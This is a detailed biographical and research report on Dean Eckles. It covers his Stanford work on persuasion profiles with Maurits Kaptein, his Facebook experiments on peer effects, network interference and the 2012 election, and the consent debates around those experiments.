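# Dean Eckles: career and research from Stanford persuasive technology to Facebook and MIT Sloan

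## Education, jobs and collaborators

Dean Eckles is a social scientist and statistician at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He studies how communication technologies, especially social media, shape people's influence on one another, and he works on statistical methods for measuring that influence. His research bears on a long-running public argument about the algorithms that select and order what people see on services such as Facebook and Twitter. Critics and defenders of those algorithms both make claims about cause and effect, for example that a feed ranked by software leaves people worse or better informed than one that shows the newest posts first. Eckles spent several years at Facebook working on the kind of experiment that can test such claims.

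In December 2021, Eckles testified before a US Senate subcommittee about how social media algorithms work. He told the senators that he did not usually work on public policy directly but had studied social media for over a decade, according to the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023). In his written statement, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021), he warned, as he does elsewhere in his research, that the effects of ranking are hard to measure even with a company's private data, partly because people change their behaviour when the algorithm changes.

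### Two friends who start running

Peer effects and homophily come up throughout his work. Suppose that two friends, Anna and Tom, both take up running in the same month. Anna may have talked about her runs until Tom joined in. That would be a peer effect, a change in one person's behaviour caused by the behaviour of people connected to them. But Anna and Tom may have become friends partly because they both like sport, and each might have started without the other. The tendency of similar people to be connected is called homophily. Or a new path near both their homes may have led each of them to start. Someone who looks only at the record of who ran and when can't distinguish these explanations, because in every case it shows two connected people with the same new habit.

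Causal inference is the set of methods for learning what a change would cause, rather than what merely occurs with it. The distinction matters when the goal is to change behavior. A shop can advertise running shoes to the friends of runners without knowing why friends resemble each other, but a town that wants to get Tom running by signing up Anna needs to know whether Anna affects Tom. Eckles made the same point in *Advancing social studies at MIT Sloan*, an August 2023 MIT News profile: "We care about prediction under intervention."

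One approach is to compare Tom with people of the same age, town and habits whose friends do not run. This works only if the comparison accounts for everything that makes Tom likely both to have a running friend and to run himself. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, call that assumption "often suspect".

A randomized experiment avoids the need for it. Researchers assign people to conditions at random, so they can attribute later differences to the condition. Internet companies call this an A/B test. For the runners, the researchers might recruit several thousand people, toss a coin for each, offer free entry to a race to those who get heads, and count how many of each group's friends start running. Shared tastes and new paths will be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference among the friends must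 come from the offer. Field experiments that can isolate peer effects are often expensive or impossible, as Eckles and Bakshy also point out, and Facebook was one of the few organisations that could run them on a large scale.

### Stanford, Nokia and Yahoo

Eckles arrived at Stanford University as an undergraduate in the fall of 2002 and, apart from a year in industry, studied there for about a decade, earning five degrees. According to MIT News, the first two were a BA in philosophy and a BS in symbolic systems, a Stanford major that combines computer science, philosophy, psychology and other subjects. He was due to go to Oxford for graduate work in philosophy but decided he wanted to "focus more on the tech side of things" and stayed at Stanford for a master's degree in symbolic systems. He then earned a master's in statistics in 2011 and a PhD in communication in 2012, with a dissertation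 on peer influence in networks. MIT Sloan lists the same five degrees but describes the two in symbolic systems as cognitive science and the statistics degree as an MS, where MIT News gives an MA. At Stanford he also did research on persuasion, in connection with the university's Persuasive Technology Lab.

Between his first master's degree and his doctorate, Eckles spent a year in industry at Nokia, the Finnish phone maker. Its offices were next to the Stanford campus, and he sometimes walked over during the workday to talk to faculty. He also worked at Yahoo before Facebook. In his testimony he described both jobs as research posts in which he studied and designed social media, so he was already working on the subject before he had access to Facebook's data.

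### Facebook, and the question of 2017

Eckles first went to Facebook as an intern around 2010, while still a doctoral student. The company had about 2,000 employees, and he became in effect the main data scientist for the product manager in charge of the platform's news feeds, the streams of posts that users scroll through. The manager wanted to know how people influence each other online and what would happen if Facebook adjusted its ranking or showed people more photos.

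The effect of showing Facebook users more photos is hard to measure. "If you show people more photos, they post more photos themselves," Eckles told MIT News. Their friends then see more photos too, and the people who post get more likes and comments, which changes their own experience. If Facebook shows extra photos to a random half of its users, many people in the other half will also see more photos because they have friends in the first half. Comparing the two halves therefore doesn't show what would happen if everyone got the extra photos. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, and Eckles has worked on this problem for much of his career.

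After finishing his PhD in 2012, he returned to Facebook for three years as a full-time researcher. NYU's *Dean Eckles*, a biography from his early years at MIT, places him on the company's Core Data Science team. He said in the testimony that he worked on the feed, messaging, advertising, survey methods and tools for randomized experiments. His colleague Eytan Bakshy created PlanOut, Facebook's open-source framework for designing and running such experiments, and Eckles co-authored the 2014 paper that presented it.

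Product work and academic research overlapped. Facebook's product teams often tested changes to the site by showing them to a random group of users. *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016) used data from one such test, which varied how comments appeared beneath posts.

The evidence suggests that Eckles stopped being a Facebook employee when he moved to MIT Sloan, although some accounts of his career extend the Facebook years to 2017. MIT News dates the move to 2015, and MIT Sloan's notice of new faculty introduced him as an assistant professor who came from Facebook. He continued to do contract work for the company. In a note to their June 2017 paper, Eckles and Bakshy state that Eckles had previously been an employee and "is a contractor with Facebook". By December 2021 he was describing himself as previously "a scientist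 and consultant" there, so the consulting had ended by then. The 2017 note provides the only firm date for this work, and there is no record of exactly when it began or ended.

The affiliations printed on his papers probably added to the confusion. The 2016 paper lists him at both MIT and Facebook. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, April 2017), a study of the 2012 US election, lists Facebook but not MIT. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (Taylor and Eckles, 2017), which appeared five months later, lists only MIT. Authors often list the institution where they did the work, and publication can lag by years, so the April paper is weak evidence about where he worked that spring.

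### MIT since 2015

Eckles, who has a doctorate in communication, joined MIT Sloan's Marketing Group. Its members have interests including cognitive science, advertising and the dynamics of social networks, and Eckles has praised the group for not making people fit "narrowly defined tracks". By late 2021 he was an associate professor and held the Mitsubishi Career Development professorship, a chair for younger faculty. He was teaching analytics to students in the professional degree programs and research methods to doctoral students. MIT gave him tenure in 2022.

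He is now the William F. Pounds Professor of Management and a Professor of Marketing. He seems to have been promoted to full professor between September 2024, when the MIT Statistics + Data Science Center's *Dean Eckles* page still listed him as an associate professor, and October 2025, when Yale FDS's workshop speaker biography, *Dean Eckles*, listed him as the Pounds Professor. These dates are approximate because university web pages are often out of date.

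Associate director is the better-supported current title for Eckles at MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS), a cross-disciplinary institute within the university's college of computing, though some MIT pages list him as affiliate faculty. He was listed as affiliated faculty in his December 2021 testimony and in an August 2023 MIT News profile. The statistics center listed him as associate director by September 2024, and MIT Sloan's profile still did in April 2026. The exception to this sequence is the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's page *Dean Eckles*, which lists him as affiliate faculty next to publications that run to August 2026. Someone probably updated the publications without changing the older biography. Eckles also leads the Data and Analytics group at the Initiative, a research center within MIT Sloan.

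### Bakshy, Ugander and Aral

Eytan Bakshy, one of the three collaborators most important to this report, is a director and research scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, where he leads a team that develops methods for adaptive experiments. He and Eckles worked together on PlanOut, several large studies of peer effects and the 2012 election experiment. They have continued to collaborate more than a decade after Eckles left the company. Their August 2026 paper with others, based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, is about how firms can use short experiments to make decisions that hold up in the long run.

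Johan Ugander has been an associate professor of statistics and data science at Yale since July 2025. According to his own page, he was affiliated with Facebook's data science team from 2010 to 2014. He wrote *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks* (2017) with Eckles and Brian Karrer. The paper is about ways to reduce the bias that interference causes.

Sinan Aral is the David Austin Professor at MIT Sloan and, according to MIT Sloan's *Sinan Aral*, director of the Initiative on the Digital Economy. His work with Eckles includes *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine*, an experiment that told people in an international survey how many others in their country would accept a vaccine.

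### Money and access

Eckles disclosed his ties to industry in the written testimony. As of December 2021 he was a consultant to Twitter. Amazon, Boston Globe Media, Facebook, IBM, the World Bank and the US Air Force had funded his research, the Air Force through a subcontract from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Amazon, Facebook and Netflix had sponsored a conference that he helped to organise. He had significant financial interests in Amazon, GoFundMe, Google and Salesforce. Some of his research relied on data agreements with unnamed companies, including retailers, Internet companies and fitness companies. He also advised collaborators, often students, who were employees or consultants of other companies, including Facebook.

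Eckles reported a significant financial interest in Facebook in both the 2016 and the 2017 papers, but his 2021 list of financial interests does not include the company. He said the list covered the interests relevant to the hearing and referred readers to his website for the rest. A stake in Facebook would have been relevant to a hearing on social media algorithms, so he had probably given it up by then. He was consulting for Twitter when he testified, and Twitter's ranking was among the subjects he discussed.

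Eckles probably could not have done the Facebook research without ties of this kind, because nobody outside the company could randomly vary what its users saw. The ties also meant that Facebook employed the people measuring its effects. Eckles and his two coauthors on the 2016 paper disclose in its conflict of interest statement that they all worked for the company while they did the research. They placed their analysis code and aggregate statistics in a public archive at Harvard. Other researchers can use these to check the main calculations, but they would need Facebook's cooperation to repeat the experiment.

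## Persuasion experiments at Stanford

At Stanford, Eckles ran persuasion experiments on groups of students. He wanted to know how a message on a website or phone affects individual readers, and how much the effect varies among them.

### Fogg's lab and *Mobile Persuasion*

B. J. Fogg, a psychologist, founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998 to study how computers can change what people think and do. The lab first studied the credibility of websites. Its *About the Web Credibility Project* lists questions such as what makes people believe what they find on the web and how design affects that judgement. Around 2004 Fogg became interested in mobile phones. According to *Mobile devices*, a Stanford news release by Viñas (2007), he expected phones to overtake television as a platform for persuasion within a decade. The National Science Foundation gave the lab a grant for this work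 in 2005, and by early 2007 most of its research was about phones.

Fogg names Eckles among his former students and lab members on *Stanford*, a page on his website. The lab had only eight students in 2007, and Eckles seems to have been one of the more active people around it. That year he wrote a paper and edited a book with Fogg. He also helped organise an academic conference on persuasive technology at Stanford (de Kort, IJsselsteijn and colleagues, 2007).

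In *The Behavior Chain for Online Participation* (2007), Fogg and Eckles examined more than 50 popular web services to see how they turned visitors into regular users. They found a common sequence in which people first hear about a service and visit it, then decide to try it and sign up. Later they add content, invite others and keep coming back, and what they add attracts newcomers. The main example was LinkedIn, the professional networking site, where someone without an account could search for a colleague's name and find a bare public profile but had to register to see the rest. Fogg and Eckles advised designers to follow the pattern. Because they had looked only at popular services, they could not tell whether unpopular ones had used the same steps and failed.

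The book, *Mobile Persuasion*, grew out of a February 2007 conference at Stanford that drew about 260 people from universities and industry. According to Experientia's notice of the book (2007), it presents 20 perspectives on how designers can use mobile devices to motivate and influence people. Health was a large theme at the conference. One speaker described a service whose users photographed their meals for nutrition coaches to review, and another described a text-message service about sexual health that received 4,500 inquiries in six months. Fogg told Viñas that such examples prove mobile persuasion can improve people's lives. The 4,500 inquiries show that people used the service, but without a comparison group they can't show that it changed anyone's behavior.

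Eckles's own chapter was called "Redefining persuasion for a mobile world". He cited it three years later when discussing whether a technology counts as persuasive because its designer intends to change people or because it succeeds in changing them. His later paper used the designer's intention as the criterion.

### Persuasion profiles

That later paper was *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010), written with Maurits Kaptein, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. It distinguishes two ways a system can adapt to its user. A bookshop's recommender that chooses which novel to show each customer is adapting the end, which is what the shop wants the customer to buy. Another shop might adapt the means by showing everyone the same novel but telling one customer that experts recommend it and another that it is almost out of stock.

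Kaptein and Eckles described the means in terms of influence strategies, general ways of persuading that can take many forms. An appeal to authority cites an expert, an appeal to consensus cites what most people choose, and an appeal to scarcity stresses that supplies are short. A persuasion profile is a set of estimates of how strongly each strategy affects a particular person. A company could base it on demographic or personality data, but Kaptein and Eckles expected profiles to draw on the records websites were already keeping of how people responded to sales messages. If a shop sorts its messages by strategy, a customer's response to one expert endorsement also helps it predict her response to others.

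Fogg had used the term "persuasion profiling" in lectures since 2004. He had also warned policymakers about the practice. A statement from his lab, reproduced in LittleSis' *Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab*, mentions a 2006 video for the US Federal Trade Commission that covered the political use of such profiles. Kaptein and Eckles wrote that they chose the term because it would make readers uneasy.

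One was that a company can learn a person's profile in one setting and use it in another. In their opening scenario, a bookshop discovers that a customer tends to buy what famous authors recommend and sells her profile to a political party. At the next election she gets a leaflet full of endorsements from respected commentators, while her neighbour's says that everyone in the neighbourhood is voting for the party.

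The scenario depends on an assumption that Kaptein and Eckles called end-independence. They accepted that a strategy may work better in some settings than in others, but the gap between one person's response and the average response has to stay roughly constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert endorsements raise people's interest in a book by 5 points on average and their interest in an exercise plan by 1 point. If Anna's interest in the book rises by 8 points, 3 more than average, her interest in the exercise plan should rise by about 4 points, also 3 more than average. Kaptein and Eckles admitted that they did not yet have much direct evidence for this assumption. They pointed to need for cognition, a measure of how much people like to think arguments through, which predicts how people process messages about both policies and products.

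Their other concern was secrecy. A recommender usually gains by telling customers that it picked a book for them. A system that adapts how it persuades each person may lose by disclosing this, because people who learn that an argument was chosen to suit their weaknesses may examine it more carefully and resist. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the tailoring secret. Kaptein and Eckles added that an exercise app might sometimes send a message that is likely to work less well, just to learn how the user reacts, because a more precise profile is worth more to the company or to a buyer. The user would think that the app was only trying to get her to exercise.

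In another of Kaptein and Eckles's examples, a fitness service sends John recommendations from a doctor. John has always disliked authority, and after three weeks he exercises less than before. Kaptein and Eckles argued that the designers were at fault for failing to adapt, since they could have predicted that some users would react this way. They did not conclude that profiling is always wrong, but they stopped short of saying that the designers should have built profiles, because the problems of reuse and secrecy would remain.

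*Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) reports two studies in which involving users in the choice of strategy could increase compliance, while disclosing the intent to persuade could reduce it. The result on disclosure supports the worry about secrecy. The result on choice suggests that a simpler solution in John's case may be for the fitness service to ask him whether he wants to hear from doctors.

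### The 2012 experiments

Profiling is worth a company's effort only if people respond quite differently to the same strategy. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012), Kaptein and Eckles set out to measure those differences.

In Study 1, 179 university and community college students rated 14 science fiction novels online. Each novel came with a supposed reason for its selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!", an appeal to consensus. The analysis used eight of the messages, two each for authority, consensus and scarcity, and two controls that used no strategy. Students used ten-point scales to answer four questions about each book, including how much they would enjoy it and how likely they were to buy it. Kaptein and Eckles randomized the order of the strategies but kept the books in the same order, so different students saw the same book with different appeals.

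Authority and consensus raised the ratings by similar amounts on average, and both effects were statistically significant. The estimate for scarcity was also positive but not statistically significant.

Individual students differed widely from these averages. Kaptein and Eckles compared three statistical models. In the first, a strategy had the same effect on everyone. In the second, some people were more persuadable than others in general. The third, which fitted best, gave each person a separate response to each strategy. Some students rated books higher when an expert endorsed them and lower when the crowd did, and others did the reverse. The estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41.3% of the students (95% confidence interval 35.8% to 45.3%).

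This can happen when the average effect is positive. Suppose the effects of a strategy follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Zero is then half a standard deviation below the mean, so about 31% of people respond negatively. That share depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. If the consensus estimates in Study 1 were normally distributed, a negative share of 41% would imply a standard deviation between four and five times the average effect.

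The 41% is probably too high, as Kaptein and Eckles acknowledged. Each student saw only two consensus messages, both in one sitting, so a passing mood or a dislike of one novel could look like a dislike of the strategy. Still, some of the negative responses look real. By a stricter count, 23 students (12.8%) had estimates significantly below zero, while chance would produce about four or five at the usual 5% threshold if consensus messages had no effect on anyone.

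Study 2 tested whether the differences in people's responses to the strategies merely reflected passing moods. Seventy community college students tried out what they believed was a new online bookshop, in three sessions about a week apart. Each session had around 20 tasks, six of which involved finding and rating a book, so each student rated 18 books in total, six for each strategy. The model that included individual responses to each strategy again fitted significantly better than the one without them, so the differences between people were not just due to how they felt on one day.

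This second study had no control messages, because Kaptein and Eckles thought a heading such as "random selections" would look out of place in a shop. It could therefore show that one student consistently preferred expert picks to bestsellers while another had the opposite preference, but not that either appeal did worse than no appeal at all. The evidence that these strategies backfire on some people comes entirely from the single session of Study 1, although the abstract describes Study 2 as a replication.

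Both studies also included personality questionnaires, which explained only a small part of the variation. A company that records what people respond to could therefore learn things a questionnaire wouldn't reveal.

The participants were students who took part for course credit, and most were women (62% in Study 1 and 84% in Study 2). They rated books but did not spend their own money on them. The experiments covered three strategies and one kind of product, so they tested whether people's responses are stable over time, but not whether a profile carries over from books to politics or exercise. Kaptein and Eckles also did not show anyone messages chosen to suit them. They estimated that picking each person's best strategy could bring substantial gains, but with so few ratings per person, the strategy that looks best will often have scored highest by chance.

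### Later tests of personalized messages

Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, had already tried profiles in a working system that built them up as customers responded. He reported higher revenue when the system used them. This is better evidence of commercial value than book ratings, though it comes from a single online shop.

In another early test, described in *Individual Differences in Persuadability in the Health Promotion Domain*, Kaptein, Lacroix and Saini (2010) gave 516 office workers a short questionnaire on persuadability, with items derived from earlier work by Kaptein and Eckles. They kept the 276 workers with the highest and lowest scores. Half received a plain invitation to a lunchtime walk, and half received one with appeals to authority, scarcity and consensus. Among high scorers, the appeals raised the share who clicked on the invitation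 from 14.1% to 30.4%. Among low scorers, they made almost no difference (17.2% without appeals and 16.7% with them). Very few people went on the walk (3.5% of those who got the appeals and 1.5% of the others), and the difference could be due to chance. The study suggests that a questionnaire can identify people who are generally easier to persuade, at least to click. It doesn't show which strategy suits which person, because everyone who received appeals received all three.

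Consensus may also backfire less often than the 41% suggests. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social media posts, and almost all moved their beliefs towards the consensus. But the tasks were very different. Agreement among several people is a reason to believe a factual claim, whereas a reader with unusual tastes may take a novel's popularity as a bad sign. Each person also made 60 judgements rather than two, so noise had less effect on individual results.

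Kaptein and Eckles worked with a few ready-made appeals, whereas large language models can write a new argument for each reader. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether such personalization helps. Participants debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, and some opponents received basic demographic information about the participant. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had this information, and had no clear advantage without it. This suggests some benefit from personalization, but a clear advantage in only one condition is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information. The demographic information also differed from a persuasion profile, which records how someone responded to earlier attempts at persuasion.

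More recent work bears on whether a profile built in one setting would work in another. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness*, used people's past activity to write profiles that help predict what will persuade them. The profiles that worked best depended on the context and on the model making the prediction, and fixed attributes of the person were less useful. If the same holds for responses to authority or consensus, a political party would gain less from a bookshop's records than Kaptein and Eckles feared. None of these studies tested this directly by measuring how the same people respond to the same strategies in two unrelated settings.

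## Experiments on social influence at Facebook

At Stanford, Eckles had tested appeals to experts and to the crowd on students who rated novels for course credit. At Facebook, he could study how millions of users responded to their own friends while using the site as usual. Facebook had run all the experiments by the end of 2012, but Eckles's papers on three of them came out in 2016 or later, after he had moved to MIT.

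### Ads and experiment software

In two 2011 experiments, Facebook randomly varied whether an ad named friends of the user who had liked the advertised page, and how many it named. Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues (2012) reported in *Social Influence in Social Advertising* that naming a second friend raised the click rate by about 10% among users with two such friends, and that adding one friend's name in small grey text to an ordinary ad raised it by 3.8% to 5.4%. Users with more friends who liked the page also clicked more when the ad named only one of them, so comparing users with more and fewer such friends, without an experiment, would have overestimated the effect of the names.

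*Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes how Facebook's PlanOut software works. A researcher writes a short script specifying what to randomize (users, posts, or pairs of a viewer and a post) and with what probabilities, and the software gives each user the same version on every visit. The script is also a precise record of the design, which makes an experiment easier to check and repeat.

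### Nudging friends to comment

People who get more comments and likes on Facebook also tend to post more. The comments may encourage them, or these people may have more friends and spend more time on the site. Researchers can't order people's friends to write comments at random, but in a peer encouragement design they make it slightly easier for some people's friends to act. Eckles used this design in his dissertation, *Identifying peer effects in online communication* (2012), and found positive peer effects in expressions of gratitude on Facebook.

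He then applied the idea on a much larger scale with Bakshy and René Kizilcec, a communication researcher at Stanford. Their data came from a product test that ran for three weeks in September and October 2012. Facebook randomly assigned 48.9 million adults, all of whom had recently posted, to one of six conditions that determined how their posts looked in their friends' feeds. If a post had no comments or likes yet, the comment box friends saw was always open, never open, or open only when the post was at the top of the feed, which was the normal design at the time. If a post already had comments, friends saw either the comments themselves or just a count.

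Suppose Anna is in a condition with open comment boxes, Tom is in one without them, and Maria is friends with both. Maria sees a box ready to type in under Anna's posts but has to click to get one under Tom's. This makes Maria a little more likely to comment on Anna's posts, without Anna knowing why.

The different layouts raised the feedback people received (comments and likes) by 0.2% to 1.3% compared with the least encouraging condition. To estimate the effect of that feedback, Eckles and colleagues used the layout as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation that affects the outcome only through the behaviour under study. With invented numbers, if open boxes raise feedback by 1% and its recipients post 0.07% more, and all of the extra posting is due to the feedback, then each 1% increase in feedback raises posting by 0.07%.

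The estimates imply that a person who receives 10% more feedback makes 0.7% more posts and gives other people 1.1% more likes and 1.1% more comments. The person also writes 9.6% more comments on their own posts, as expected, since many of these are replies. The experiment never raised any group's average feedback by close to 10%, so these figures assume that the effect scales proportionally. They also describe the effect of comments that friends write only if the comment box is already open. Comments that friends would have written anyway may matter more.

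The method depends on three assumptions:

- The layout affects the person who posts only by changing how much feedback they get. This is fairly plausible because friends see the layout and the poster usually doesn't. But an open box might also change how soon friends comment or what they write.
- Other people's conditions do not affect the poster. Eckles and his coauthors expected this to be false, and their own results suggest that it is, since people who get more feedback give more to others.
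- Either a given percentage increase in feedback has the same effect on everyone, or the more encouraging layouts do not reduce feedback for anyone. In the second case the result is a weighted average of different people's responses.

To check the second assumption, they repeated the test for posting while allowing other people's conditions to affect a person's posting as much as nearly tripling that person's own feedback would. The effect remained statistically significant. This is good evidence that feedback increases posting, but the estimated size of the effect could still be somewhat wrong.

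They also estimated the same effects without using the random assignment, as an outside researcher would have to. For posting and for feedback to others, these observational estimates were 317% to 498% larger than the experimental ones. For comments and likes on people's own posts, they were 36% and 68% smaller. A researcher therefore can't treat an observational estimate as an upper limit on the true effect. The dissertation had also found a smaller estimate from observational data than from the experiment. Some of the gap may be due to the two methods averaging over different people and different kinds of feedback, so it may not all be bias.

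### Testing observational methods

Eckles and Bakshy made a cleaner comparison using data on link sharing from an experiment that Bakshy and other Facebook researchers had first reported in 2012. Eckles and Bakshy released their analysis as a preprint in 2017, and the journal version has a 2020 copyright date.

Facebook randomly selected a small fraction of pairs of users and web links, and hid friends' posts sharing the link from that user's feed. Users who saw a friend's post shared the link themselves 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for users who would have seen such a post had it not been hidden. Seeing the link therefore made people 6.8 times as likely to share it.

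Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomized control group with people who had not seen a friend share the link. This is the comparison someone without an experiment would have to make. It suggested that exposure made people 28.5 times as likely to share, which is 320% too high. Homophily probably explains much of the error, since people whose friends share recipes are more likely to find and share them anyway.

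They tried to correct the error by using Facebook's data about each user to estimate how likely that user was to see each link, then comparing exposed and unexposed people with similar chances. The result depended heavily on which data they used.

| Information used in the adjustment | Times as likely to share | Excess over the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
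| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | 10% |
| Randomized experiment | 6.8 | |

Adjusting for whether a person had recently shared anything from the same website removed about 91% of the bias. Adjusting for the full set of past behaviours removed 97%, and the remaining difference from the experiment was not statistically significant.

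The 320% figure also depends on expressing the effect as a ratio. Very few people share a link that no friend has shown them, so a small error in estimating that share rate changes the ratio a lot. In absolute terms, the unadjusted analysis estimated an increase in sharing of 0.126 percentage points, compared with 0.111 in the experiment, so it overestimated the number of extra shares by only about 13%.

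The adjustment worked well only for websites that enough people had shared from before the study. For the others, every version of the analysis was still badly biased. This is a serious limitation because researchers often want to study how new products or ideas spread. Eckles and Bakshy also warned that all of their data concerned one kind of behaviour on one platform. Their results don't show that the adjustment would work in studies of, say, whether obesity spreads between friends over many years.

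### Interference and graph cluster randomization

The feedback and link experiments measured how people affect their friends. A company deciding whether to change its site usually wants to know instead what would happen if everyone got the change. Interference makes an ordinary A/B test unreliable for estimating this. In Eckles's photo example, people in the control group also post more because their friends do, so the difference between the groups understates the effect of a full launch.

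In 2013 Ugander, Karrer and two colleagues proposed a remedy called graph cluster randomization. The experimenter divides the network into groups of closely connected people and randomly assigns each whole group to treatment or control, so that most people are in the same condition as most of their friends.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can help. Suppose a new feed makes a person post 2 more photos a month, plus up to 3 more in proportion to the share of their friends who also have it. If everyone gets the new feed, each person posts 2 + 3 = 5 more photos a month.

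If a separate coin toss decides whether each person gets the new feed, about half of each person's friends will have it. People with the feed post 2 + (3 × 0.5) = 3.5 extra photos, and people without it post 1.5 extra. The measured difference is 2, which leaves out the effect that comes through friends.

Now suppose the experimenter assigns whole clusters, and 80% of each person's friends are in the same cluster. The other 20% are in clusters assigned by separate coin tosses, so about half of them have the new feed. A person with the new feed then has 90% of friends with it too, and posts 2 + (3 × 0.9) = 4.7 extra photos. A person without it has 10% of friends with the new feed and posts 0.3 extra. The difference is 4.4, which is much closer to 5. The missing 0.6 comes from friendships that cross clusters.

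The first analyses of the method assumed that only the treatment of a person's direct friends matters. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander argued in *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks* (2014) that this assumption is unrealistic. If Anna's photos lead Tom to post, Tom's photos may lead his other friends to post, and so on through the network. They therefore asked whether clustering still helps when influence can travel any distance.

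They proved that it does under certain conditions. Let B<sub>ij</sub> be the effect on person i of treating person j, and suppose that these effects add up. The average effect of treating everyone is then the sum of all the B<sub>ij</sub>, divided by the number of people. Assigning people separately captures only the terms in which i and j are the same person, while assigning clusters captures every term in which i and j are in the same cluster. If none of the effects is negative, clustering can't make the bias worse, and it helps most when the clusters contain the people who influence each other. The proof doesn't cover negative effects, such as people posting less because their friends' photos already get all the attention.

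Assigning everyone in a cluster to the same condition makes the results less precise, because an experiment on 1,000 people in 50 clusters then has only 50 independent assignments. If a few clusters full of keen photographers happen to get the new feed, the result can be far off. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, Eckles and colleagues found that clustering reduced total error, which combines bias and random variation, by about 40% when friendships were tightly grouped and peer effects were moderately strong. When peer effects were weak, clustering sometimes increased total error. They also tried counting only people who had at least three quarters of their friends in the same condition. This reduced bias further but discarded so much data that total error often grew.

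Facebook later built the method into its own systems. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes two real experiments there with significant network effects, and a statistical adjustment that recovered a good deal of precision. In simulations for *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), cluster assignment cut bias by 87% to 89%. But in simulations for *Optimal Experimental Design for Network Experiments under Interference* (2026), it gave the most variable results of the designs compared, especially when communities differed in size. The method seems best suited to large networks and to changes that people are likely to pass on to their friends. Feed ranking may be one such change, since *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017), a study of LinkedIn experiments, calls it a typical case of interference.

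### The 2012 election

On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook ran an experiment on nearly all of its adult American users. In a similar experiment during the 2010 congressional elections, everyone who saw the reminder to vote could also see stories about friends who had voted, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two. In 2012 they randomized the reminder and the stories separately.

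One treatment was a banner at the top of the feed. It reminded people that it was election day, linked to polling places, had a button for telling friends they had voted, and listed up to four friends who had already pressed it. The other treatment put stories in the feed about friends who had pressed the button. Facebook gave 96% of users both treatments, 1% neither, and the rest only one.

Jones and colleagues matched about 15 million users to public voting records in 13 states. Turnout was 74.08% among those who got both treatments and 73.91% among those who got neither. The difference of 0.17 percentage points was not statistically significant. When the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, which makes the comparison more precise, the estimate was 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). They could not tell how much each treatment contributed. The separate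 estimates were 0.12 points for the banner and 0.10 for the feed stories, and neither was statistically significant.

Because nearly everyone was treated, the people who got neither treatment still had many friends who did. The 0.24 points therefore leave out most of any influence between friends. To measure this influence, the researchers compared people with different numbers of treated close friends, meaning the friends they interacted with most on Facebook. Each close friend assigned the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 points, more than chance would be likely to produce. The estimate for the feed stories was 0.01 points, which is practically nothing.

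From these figures they calculated that the experiment directly led about 90,000 people to vote and indirectly led another 180,000 to vote through the influence of close friends. These totals are very uncertain. By the same calculation, the confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about 11,000 to 160,000 voters.

The estimated direct effect was about one extra voter for every 400 people treated, which is small for each person but worthwhile for a message that costs almost nothing to send. The banner also seems to have affected the close friends of people who were assigned it, but the study found no clear effect from the messages that Facebook itself relayed from friends in the feed. The study also cannot show how much the friends' names in the banner mattered, because the banner included a reminder, a button and a link as well. MIT News's summary that get-out-the-vote messages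 "work very well, especially when relayed via friends" therefore overstates the direct effect and is misleading about the messages relayed via friends.

### Consent and access to data

One objection to these experiments is that people did not agree to take part. Facebook did not tell users about the comment-box test or ask for their informed consent. Eckles and colleagues replied that it was a routine product test with no more than minimal risk, and that the data policy users accept allows such research. Review boards at Stanford and MIT approved the use of the data only after the experiment was over. For the election study, by contrast, a board at the University of California, San Diego approved the research design.

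The reply is fairly convincing for a comment box, since Facebook had to choose some layout anyway and would not normally ask users about it. It is weaker when an experiment involves people's votes or moods. A 2014 Facebook study of how emotions spread, in which Eckles was not involved, drew criticism in the press.

In their 2017 review, Taylor and Eckles noted that asking for consent can disrupt people's use of a service, bias the sample, or change the behaviour under study. They also acknowledged that companies may not know which users are vulnerable, and that a treatment can harm people outside the experiment. Consent would not solve this last problem, because participants can't agree on behalf of others. Taylor and Eckles recommended getting prior consent whenever possible, and using smaller samples or less risky methods where these would answer the question. Smaller samples are hard to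 use in a peer encouragement design, where a gentler nudge requires more people to produce a clear result.

Researchers can sometimes study social influence without intervening. Tutterow and Saint-Jacques (2019), in *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals*, used the timing of LinkedIn's birthday and work-anniversary notifications, which prompt a member's contacts to send congratulations. They compared members whose contacts got the prompt earlier or later in the month, and found that receiving a message made people use the site more. Some common observational methods overstated the effect by as much as 2.7 times. No one missed a notification because of the study, but it depended on a chance feature of the company's systems and on access to its records.

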